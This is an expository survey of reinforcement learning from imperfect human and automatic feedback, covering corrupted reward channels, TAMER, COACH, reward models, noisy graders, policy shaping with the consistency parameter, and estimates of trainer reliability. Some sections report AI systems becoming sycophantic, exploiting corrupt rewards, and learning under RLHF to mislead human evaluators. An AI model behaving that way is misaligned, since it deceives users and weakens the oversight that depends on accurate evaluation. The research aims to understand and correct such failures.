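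The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in one world has a true reward of 0.1 in the other, and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other. No agent can therefore bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

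The grader who favours B is a small example of this problem. It could be that B succeeds 60% of the time and the grader is lenient towards it, or that B succeeds 72% of the time and the grader is accurate. The verdicts look the same in both cases, but the right choice is A in the first and B in the second.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since it allows every conceivable corruption. They then considered a much easier problem, in which the agent could reach any state and stay there, many states gave high reward, and only a few were corrupt. Even so, they constructed cases where two corrupt states were enough for the agent to settle permanently on the state that looked best but gave the least true reward. With ten states open to corruption, it would miss out on 0.9 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. An agent that knew rewards could be corrupt and tried to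 maximize the true reward did no better, because it could not learn which states were corrupt.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" traces the difficulty of detecting false rewards to the way an ordinary agent learns a state's reward, which is only by being in that state. Suppose a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Nothing the robot observes elsewhere contradicts this reading. If the robot could also learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen, for example from a supervisor's careful assessment, it could discover the fault.

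Suppose there are two states, and in each one the agent receives the report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If at most one state distorts reports, these must be true, because a false report would have to come from both. An ordinary agent sees only the 0 while in state 1 and the 1 while in state 2. It knows that at most one of these is wrong, but not which, if either. More generally, if at most q states distort reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward from any state known not to distort them, or by a majority vote among more than 2q states.

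This solution suits faulty sensors better than faulty judgement because it assumes that the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. A supervisor who wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower will rate the shower just as highly when the robot is in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for other assumptions. Feedback from elsewhere helps with human error only if its source doesn't share the mistake.

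A more modest safeguard is to have the agent choose at random among the states that look good instead of always taking the best-looking one. This can limit the damage if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### How people actually score

Even an average score can be hard to interpret when it comes from real people. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program placed in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Cobot proposed topics of conversation, introduced users to each other and started word games, and any user could reward or punish it. In five months it acted 63,123 times and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most of these users gave 20 or fewer, but one gave 594.

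Isbell and colleagues found that Cobot's average reward fell over time, normally a sign of failed learning, even though Cobot had learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted. The user with 594 responses liked "roll calls", a game in which people declare their agreement with a statement. The policy for this user chose roll calls 99% of the time, yet the user's feedback still became rarer. Satisfied users apparently saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, while others may have grown bored with things they had once enjoyed, so a falling reward could be a sign of either success or failure.

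Users also made mistakes about what they were rewarding. Cobot answered people who spoke to it, but these replies were not part of what it was learning. When someone rewarded a reply, the algorithm credited the last action Cobot had taken on its own initiative. The designers limited the influence of any one person by learning a separate policy for each user and combining the policies of those present.

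Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a person's score differs from an ordinary reward because the person has already considered the action's long-term effects. Their TAMER agent therefore learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction without adding up future scores. In the corridor, a trainer who rewards steps to the left and ignores steps to the right no longer traps the agent in a loop, because "left" has the higher prediction on every square. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent.

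This design protects the agent from some of the trainer's habits, but not from the trainer's mistaken beliefs. Knox and Stone state that the agent cannot measure its own performance and that the trainer alone defines the best policy. The agent also depends on the trainer for exploration, because it tries something new only after punishment has made its top-rated action look worse than another. Knox and Stone note that this exploration isn't enough if the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions.

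TAMER also assumes that the score for an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving. An experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* contradicts this. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares, scoring every step from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, it crossed the green squares, made a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, it made the detour for all groups.

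Whether participants praised or criticised the first step of the detour depended on what their dog had done before. On average, they gave the step +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had made the detour all along, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

The researchers propose that people score an action's *advantage*, its value compared with the agent's current behaviour:

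A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of continuing from state s as the agent currently behaves. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst one, and about −1 for an agent that nearly always takes the best one. This explains why the scores changed sign, but not why a dog that kept making the same detour received the lowest average score, since its advantage was 0. The trainers probably also compared the detour with the route they wanted.

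The researchers' algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely after any positive score and less likely after any negative one. In TAMER, praise can make an action less likely. The researchers first used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, which produced a high predicted score for staying. They then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed, but a single, weaker reward for staying lowered that prediction so much that the robot moved forward. For example, if the predictions are 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.5 reduces the prediction for staying to 2.5. COACH avoids this problem and learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, though one of the researchers was the trainer. It still reinforces a wrong action if the trainer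 praises it.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

If a person's standard keeps shifting, it may help to ask which of two behaviours is better instead of asking for a score. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952. It gives each behaviour a number r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

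Only the difference between the two numbers matters. At a difference of 0 the probability is 50%, at 1 it is 73% and at 2 it is 88%. A neural network called a *reward model* learns these numbers by minimizing the loss

L = −Σ [ y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A) ]

where y is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B and 0.5 if they had no preference. The agent then learns from the reward model's output as it would from any other reward.

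The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they become extremely rare when one behaviour is much better. At a difference of 10, it expects the person to choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. People press the wrong key more often than that, and a single such label would add 10 to the loss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time:

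P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.05

With this error term, one contrary label can add at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3 to the loss, so a mistaken label distorts the model less.

Without an error term, random mistakes mainly make differences in reward look smaller. If the true difference between A and a worse behaviour is 2 and 20% of the labels are reversed, people appear to prefer A 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the model estimates a difference of about 1. A still ranks higher. But if raters unconsciously add 3 points to any answer that looks thorough, the model learns those points as part of the reward, and an error term does not remove them. Testing the model on new labels from the same raters will not expose the problem, because a model that has learned their bias predicts their labels better.

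*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used comparisons to cope with shifting standards. Its data came from 50 people who scored agents live in three video-game tasks, for five or ten minutes each. Very similar clips received very different scores at different times. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since each clip contained only three images. For example, an agent's third visit to an empty corner deserves less praise than its first, even if the images look the same.

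Their method compares clips only within windows of about five seconds, because a person's standard has little time to change in that period. Each window contains ten scored clips, which form 45 pairs, and a score difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. The agents first learned from live human scores combined with an occasional environment reward. After the people left, the agents continued learning from the reward models.

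For the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this worked better than a model that predicted the raw scores. With all 50, it did slightly worse on one of the three tasks. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the vote shares. Agents using this model did best on all three tasks, and on two of them they outperformed agents with a reward designed by experts. Voting can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share.

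### Noisy labels and graders in language models

For mathematics and programming, developers train language models with automatic graders as well as human comparisons. Some results from 2025 suggested that training with automatic graders can tolerate many grading errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of a grader's outputs while training the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the grader made no errors. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, errors at this rate could have required up to 25 times as many samples.

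A high score after training on bad rewards does not prove that the model learned from them. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different kinds of rewards. Random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, rewards for incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewards for correct answers by 29.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families did not show similar gains. Much of Qwen's improvement probably came from skills it already had, which almost any reward would have brought out.

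Automatic graders can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and the two error rates can differ. A simple checker might reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, while a language model acting as a grader might accept a wrong answer that looks convincing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections. One uses both error rates, much like the correction for reversed scores, and the other needs only the rate of wrongful rejections. Both worked better than uncorrected training in mathematics. A second language model helps estimate the rate of wrongful rejections by rechecking answers that the simple checker has rejected. This gives the learner evidence from outside the original grader, although the two may still share some errors.

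Errors in human comparisons seem to do more damage than errors by an automatic grader. Gao, Alon and Metzler found in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) that a 10-point increase in the share of wrong labels could lower a model's win rate by 30 points. One possible reason for the difference is that an automatic grader keeps judging new answers, so its random errors can average out, while a model may train repeatedly on the same wrong labels in a fixed dataset. Errors in real data are also not necessarily random. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, a bias that a correction for randomly flipped labels would miss.

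### Agreeable and convincing answers

In April 2025, a systematic error in human feedback affected ChatGPT. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of good advice. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

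The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is the same kind of error as the grader's leniency towards method B, since bad answers can pass if they are agreeable. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, so the ratings may explain only part of the problem.

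OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new model in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user comparison was a poor safeguard against this error because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

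*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already provided evidence of this bias. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view over a correct one.

Training can also make raters less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. The training made the models better at convincing people, but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The researchers could detect these errors because they had correct answers and program tests that did not depend on the raters.

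This result undermines corrections that assume a fixed error rate. In the example with two methods, the grader passed 30% of B's failures throughout. But a model trained on the grader's verdicts can learn to produce more of the failures that pass, so an error rate measured before training may be far too low by the end.

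## Policy shaping and the consistency parameter

In *policy shaping*, the agent again receives its environment reward. The trainer still calls an action "right" or "wrong", but the agent now treats the label as evidence about which action is best, not as a reward. Going back and forth in the corridor therefore earns nothing, so the loops that added rewards can cause do not arise. The agent decides how far to trust a label using a single number, the *consistency parameter* C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best action.

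Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced the approach in *Policy Shaping*, with the algorithm Advise. They assumed that the trainer knows the right answer and that every error comes from random noise between what the trainer means and what the agent receives, as when the trainer hits the wrong key.

### From labels to probabilities

Suppose the agent has stepped left from square 3 several times, and the trainer has called the step "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If stepping left is the correct action, these labels had a probability proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If it is incorrect, the probability was proportional to Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ. Advise starts out considering both equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

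P(left is correct) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ], where Δ = u − v

Only the difference Δ matters, so three "right" labels have the same effect as thirteen "right" and ten "wrong" labels. The table shows the result for different trainers.

| C | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.999999 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
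| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.000001 |

Each additional "right" multiplies the odds that the action is correct by C/(1 − C), which is 4 for C = 0.8 but only 1.2 for C = 0.55. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the labels carry no information. Below 0.5, a "right" lowers the odds. A trainer who is wrong 80% of the time is therefore as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the agent knows it. Without that knowledge, the agent can't learn reliably once half or more of the labels are wrong. In tests with artificial errors in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), agents that learned only from feedback converged fully when fewer than half of the labels were wrong, but their learning was not robust at 50% or above.

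### Combining labels with experience

The formula judges every action separately, so it might rate two of four actions as probably correct. Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that the trainer has one best action in mind for each state. Praise for one action is then evidence against all the others, and the probability of action a is proportional to

C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all other actions)

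The odds of action a over action b are C/(1 − C) raised to the power Δ(a) − Δ(b). Take a state with four actions, no earlier labels and C = 0.8. One "right" raises the probability of the labelled action from 25% to 57% and leaves 14% for each of the others. One "wrong" lowers the labelled action's probability from 25% to 8% and leaves 31% for each of the others, so it gives the agent little guidance on which action to take.

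The agent also needs probabilities from its own experience. Advise gets these from Bayesian Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value, with a probability for each, where ordinary Q-learning stores one estimate. The agent draws a value for every action, notes which action has the highest, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that an action wins is the estimated probability that it is the best one. Advise multiplies this probability, π_R, by the one from the labels, π_F, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

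π(a) ∝ π_R(a) · π_F(a)

Suppose unlucky early attempts have led the agent to give "left" on square 3 a probability of only 30%, while the trainer's labels give "left" a Δ of 3 and "right" has no labels. With C = 0.8, the labels favour "left" by 64 to 1, and the combined probability of "left" is 96%. With C = 0.55, they favour it by only 1.8 to 1, and the combined probability is 44%, so the agent is still more likely to choose "right".

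One reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The researchers replied, in an exchange that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper, that the method already weights the sources by reliability. An unreliable trainer's labels produce nearly equal probabilities for all actions, so multiplying by these probabilities changes little. Their answer holds if C is correct and the labels are independent.

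### Tests with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small video games. In Pac-Man, on a 5-by-5 grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4-by-4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 at every time step. A simulated trainer labelled a fraction L of the agent's actions, and each label was correct with probability C. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the environment reward for all but one of them, so that the assumption of a single best action was true.

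They compared Advise with ordinary reward shaping and with two methods that Knox and Stone (2012) had tested in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, where "MDP reward" means the environment reward. As implemented for the comparison, the three other methods keep a table H(s, a) of the trainer's feedback, which records "right" as a positive number and "wrong" as the negative of that number. They also keep a weight B(s, a), which rises by 1 each time the trainer gives feedback and falls by 0.001 at each time step without feedback.

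- *Action Biasing* takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + B(s, a)H(s, a). Like PIES, it leaves the Q-values themselves alone.
- *Control Sharing* takes the action with the best feedback with probability B, or always if B is above 1. Otherwise the agent decides for itself.
- *Reward shaping* adds B(s, a)H(s, a) to the environment reward.

On Mountain Car and cart-pole, Knox and Stone had found that human feedback helped more when it influenced the choice of action more directly and altered the Q-value updates less. Action Biasing and Control Sharing were therefore the strongest alternatives available.

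The results below show the total reward over 300 attempts, compared with an agent with no trainer and scaled by the maximum possible reward. Zero means the trainer made no difference. The learning curves are averages of 500 runs.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
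| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the original table, the names of the two middle settings don't match their parameters. "Reduced Consistency" is listed with L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and "Reduced Frequency" with L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. The paper's text and learning curves pair them the other way round, and the text attributes the worst losses to inconsistent feedback. The names are therefore probably right and the parameters swapped, so the table above switches the parameters back. The amount of information in each kind of feedback also supports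 this reading. A label that is correct 55% of the time carries about 0.007 bits, so a perfect label after every tenth action conveys roughly fourteen times as much information per action as a 55%-correct label after every action. It would be strange if Advise had learned more from the less informative feedback.

Advise had the best average in six of the eight cases and never fell noticeably below the agent without a trainer. Action Biasing and reward shaping both did better than Advise in Pac-Man with moderately good feedback. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing gave the trainer's feedback too much weight, which happened to push the agent towards the goal. Action Biasing also led in Frogger with 55% correct labels, but by less than the variation between runs.

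Control Sharing's loss of 2.87 comes from how it sets its weight, B. A single label raises B to 1, which gives the trainer full control of that choice, and B takes 1,000 time steps without a label to fade to zero. When every action is labeled, B does not fade to zero, so a trainer barely better than chance controls almost the whole run.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because Advise used a value of C suited to each setting while the other methods kept the parameters that had worked best with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that the other methods might have done better with different parameters, and they varied the size of the feedback reward in Action Biasing. Large values worked well with moderate feedback, but with 55% correct labels in Pac-Man the best value was zero, which means ignoring the trainer.

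The three other methods also needed new settings when the game grew. In a 6-by-6 version of Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, feedback had almost no effect on them because its weight faded before the agent had learned the game. An agent using Advise still learned faster than one without a trainer. The consistency parameter, C, did not have to change because it describes the trainer rather than the game.

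### A wrong estimate of C

In practice the agent has only an estimate, Ĉ, of the trainer's consistency. Griffith and colleagues tried three values of Ĉ with a trainer who labelled half of the actions and was correct 80% of the time. With Ĉ = 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than it would have alone. It wasted good feedback because it needed seven net labels to become as confident as one label from this trainer should have made it.

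With Ĉ = 1.0, the agent learned faster than with the correct value of 0.8. At that value, the odds factor C/(1 − C) is infinite, so the agent always takes the action with the best record of labels, even if that action leads by only one label. This probably helped because labels were plentiful and the games were tiny. The majority of labels was soon right almost everywhere, and further doubt only wasted moves.

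Griffith and colleagues warned that an overestimate can produce a suboptimal policy, especially if feedback is very rare. In the corridor, suppose the first label on square 3 is a random error that marks "left" as wrong. An agent with Ĉ = 1.0 then always steps right there, and it reconsiders only when the trainer has criticised that step too. This takes about three visits on average if the trainer is correct 80% of the time and labels half of the actions, but about 170 visits if the trainer labels one action in a hundred. A reviewer had asked for tests with labels on fewer than 1% of actions, but the rarest feedback in the published experiments was 10%.

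The published paper recommends the closest possible overestimate of C, as a reviewer had suggested. A shorter version by Griffith and colleagues calls the benefit of overestimating slight and recommends a value as close to the true one as possible. The shorter version's advice is safer, because the evidence for overestimating comes from two small games in which all errors were random. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) list the need to know C in advance among the main limitations of Advise, and their extension avoids guessing C by estimating it for each trainer during learning.

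### Ten copies of one mistake

A person who repeats a mistake can mislead the agent even when the agent has the correct value of C. Suppose a pillar hides the exit from a trainer, who therefore labels the correct move, "left" on square 3, as wrong ten times. With Ĉ = 0.8, Advise multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong action by 4 for each label, so they reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

This would be reasonable if the labels were independent, since a careless trainer who knows the answer would make ten errors in a row only once in ten million times. But a trainer with a fixed belief repeats an error for the same reason they first made it, so the other nine labels add no information and the odds should have stayed at 4 to 1. Even a small risk of such beliefs limits how much evidence repeated labels can provide. If the trainer is firmly mistaken about one square in a hundred, no number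 of identical labels can justify odds above 99 to 1.

A higher estimate of C makes the problem worse. The same ten labels give odds of 7 to 1 with Ĉ = 0.55, about 4,800 to 1 with 0.7, and 3.5 billion to 1 with 0.9. Overestimating C was harmless in Griffith and colleagues' games because their simulated trainer made random errors instead of consistently favoring a wrong action.

The environment reward could still correct the agent, but only if the agent goes left often enough to learn what happens. At odds of a million to one, and with no strong preference from its own Q-values, it almost never will. Cederborg and colleagues used a version of policy shaping in which the agent's own preference for an action depends on e^(Q/1.5). With their setting of Ĉ = 0.7, offsetting ten wrong labels would require the correct action's Q-value to be almost 12 points higher than an unlabelled action's. In Pac-Man,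 where dying loses 500 points, the reward can quickly outweigh bad advice to run into a ghost. But bad advice to take a detour that loses three points could influence the agent's moves indefinitely.

A reviewer of Griffith and colleagues' paper raised a related worry, that good trainers change what they reward as the learner improves. Someone teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The researchers replied that such feedback would guide the agent's exploration, and that the agent's own learned values would produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsided. But the Advise formula gives every label equal weight, however old it is. If a trainer calls an early step "right" five times and later calls it "wrong" three times, Δ is 2 and the agent still treats the step as approved.

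Developers of current AI systems face the same problem when they ask several language models to judge an answer and treat agreement as confirmation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (odds of about 10 to 1), whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time (about 10,000 to 1).

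Kohli's calculation uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As a rough guide, if ten labels in Advise were equivalent to only 3.5 independent labels, the odds at Ĉ = 0.8 would be 128 to 1.

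More accurate judges were not more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies, which were right 91–93% of the time. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. C measures only how often a judge is right, so a learner given the exact value of C can still be far too confident when judges agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

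### Human teachers

Two years after Advise appeared, Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers. The volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and did a practice evaluation. They then watched five-minute videos of games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set Ĉ to 0.7 for everyone, gave each person's labels to a new agent, had it play 1,000 games, and recorded its average score.

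For comparison, a simulated trainer evaluated the same videos. It had learned one policy that always won, and it gave positive feedback on actions that matched this policy and negative feedback on those that did not. It gave no feedback on moves it had not encountered while learning the policy.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
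| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

With open instructions, people's labels raised the score twice as much as the simulated trainer's did on board 2 and more than three times as much on board 3, although the researchers had expected people to do worse. The simulated trainer often criticised moves that would have won the game in a different way. People recognised several good strategies and did not discourage them.

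The simulated trainer's feedback was perfectly consistent with its own policy, but it made systematic errors in judging whether a move was good. Its C would be 1 if measured against its policy and lower if measured against the quality of the moves. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by penalising all but one of the equally good actions, but real games do not have such penalties. Cederborg and colleagues used the formula that evaluates each action separately, so approval of one strategy did not count against another.

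These results support policy shaping with human labels, but they barely test it against repeated mistakes. Volunteers had little opportunity to misjudge the same move ten times in a five-minute video, and at Ĉ = 0.7 a single wrong label shifts the odds by a factor of only 2.3. The volunteers judged recordings, so their standards could not shift in response to the agent's progress. Cederborg and colleagues did not vary Ĉ, so the experiment cannot show whether 0.7 was a good choice.

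### Interpreting silence

Advise ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting it as a "right" or a "wrong" label. Counting it as "right" improved learning on both boards. It was the better choice even when the people giving labels had been told that silence would mean "bad".

This does not prove that the volunteers were silent because they approved. The researchers also trained an agent on labels that called every recorded move good, and it did significantly better than one trained on labels that called every move bad. The recorded moves were better than random ones, which almost always led to death, so any approval of them helped. Treating silence as approval could do harm if the videos showed a poor player.

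Fixed interpretations like these ignore differences between trainers. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduces SABL, an algorithm that accounts for a trainer's habits. An explicit label changes the odds that an action is correct by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the trainer's error rate, as in Advise with C = 1 − ε. Silence multiplies those odds by the probability of silence after a correct action divided by its probability after an incorrect one.

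If the two probabilities are equal, silence carries no information, as Advise assumes. For the reward-giving trainer in the first section, the factor is about 1/6. Two silences are then stronger evidence against an action than one explicit "wrong", whose factor is 1/19.

A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers these habits during training. Once explicit labels have made the correct action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after correct or incorrect actions in those situations. It then applies what it has learned to situations with few or no labels.

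Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online, with people training an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. The rats came from twelve places, and for each one the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in. In the first study, SABL, which treats silence as uninformative, learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated labels as numerical rewards. In the second study, whose participants came from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Dog trainers were more likely to reward good actions and ignore bad ones, so SABL discarded much of the information in their silence.

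The first study supports treating feedback as evidence about actions, and the second suggests that learning a trainer's habits helps further. However, the task was easy because every situation had one correct action and no action affected what came next. I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, although Cobot's users gave fewer rewards once they were satisfied. If an agent has learned that silence means disapproval and the trainer then leaves the room, ten silences after a correct action will lead the agent to calculate odds of more than 70 million to one that the action is wrong.

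## Estimating how reliable each trainer is

Advise needs a value for C before the first label arrives, and usually nobody knows the right one. But an agent with an environment reward gradually learns which actions are good, so it can check the trainer's labels against its own experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) adds such a check to Advise and extends the algorithm to several trainers.

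### Checking labels against experience

While the agent is still learning, it doesn't know for certain which action is best. Yamagata and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for estimating a quantity that depends on a hidden fact. Suppose the trainer has called an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. The agent starts with C = 0.5 and repeats two steps until the estimate settles:

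- It calculates the probability P that the action is best. For this it combines the labels, weighted by the current estimate of C, with its own Q-learning policy.
- It sets C to the expected share of correct labels, [P·u + (1 − P)·v] / (u + v).

Suppose the agent's own policy gives "left" on square 3 a probability of 90%, and the trainer has called that step "right" three times and "wrong" once. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so P is 0.9 and the new estimate of C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.70. With C at 0.70, the labels raise P to 0.98, which raises C to 0.74, where it stays. If the policy had given "left" only 10%, the same labels would have led to a C of 0.26, and the agent would have concluded that a decent trainer is usually wrong. If the policy had given it 50%, C would have stayed at 0.5, because the agent would have had nothing to compare the labels with.

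When a trainer's labels all agree, a slight preference in the policy is enough to push the estimate of the trainer's reliability to an extreme. If the policy favours "left" by 53% to 47% and the trainer has called "left" "wrong" ten times, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.47, then to 0.21, and then almost to 0.

The agent makes this estimate for individual actions in individual states and averages the results into one C per trainer, giving more weight to states with many labels and large Q-values. Since the Q-values start at 0, states that the agent knows little about hardly count at first. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting works only if the Q-values start near 0. An agent that starts with a Q-value of 100 for the wrong end of the corridor would give the most weight to the state where its Q-values are least accurate.

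To combine feedback from several trainers, the agent multiplies the odds implied by each trainer's feedback. Suppose three trainers have consistencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The first calls "left" right, and the other two call it wrong. A majority vote would reject "left", but the combined odds are 9 × 2/3 × 4 = 24 to 1 in its favour, because the third trainer is usually wrong and its criticism therefore counts as evidence for "left". *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) also accounts for the trainers' trustworthiness, but it turns their combined verdict into a reward, which brings back the risk of loops.

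### Eight trainers

Yamagata and colleagues tested their method on a 5-by-5 Pac-Man grid with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled 20% of the agent's actions. On average over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the agent that estimated C learned faster than plain Q-learning and faster than an agent that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. All eight estimates converged to the true values.

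A fixed C wastes much of the information in the labels. If every label has the same weight, the trainer at 0.2 cancels out the one at 0.8 on average, 0.3 cancels out 0.7, and 0.4 cancels out 0.6. The trainer at 0.5 adds only noise, so only the labels from the trainer at 0.9 have a net effect on average. A typical set of eight labels, one from each trainer, then shifts the odds towards the truth by a factor of about 3, compared with about 70 with the correct values of C.

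In tests with one trainer at a time, trainers helped more the further their C was from 0.5, and those at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful, as the Advise formula predicts. This symmetry depends on having only two possible labels, because reversing a wrong label then gives the right one. It disappears when trainers recommend actions, since someone who always recommends a wrong action out of four rules out only that action and leaves three.

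Assuming a C of 0.8 for each of these trainers severely harmed learning. Griffith (2013) had reported that Advise works well with an inaccurate estimate, but the trainer in that test was right 80% of the time and all three estimates were above 0.5. The agent in that test misjudged how much to trust the labels, but it was always correct to treat them as more likely right than wrong.

### Mirror-image trainers

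Without an environment reward, the agent cannot tell whether to trust a trainer's labels or reverse them. Suppose a trainer in a corridor always praises steps to the left. The trainer is always correct if the exit is on the left and always wrong if it is on the right. The labels are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help.

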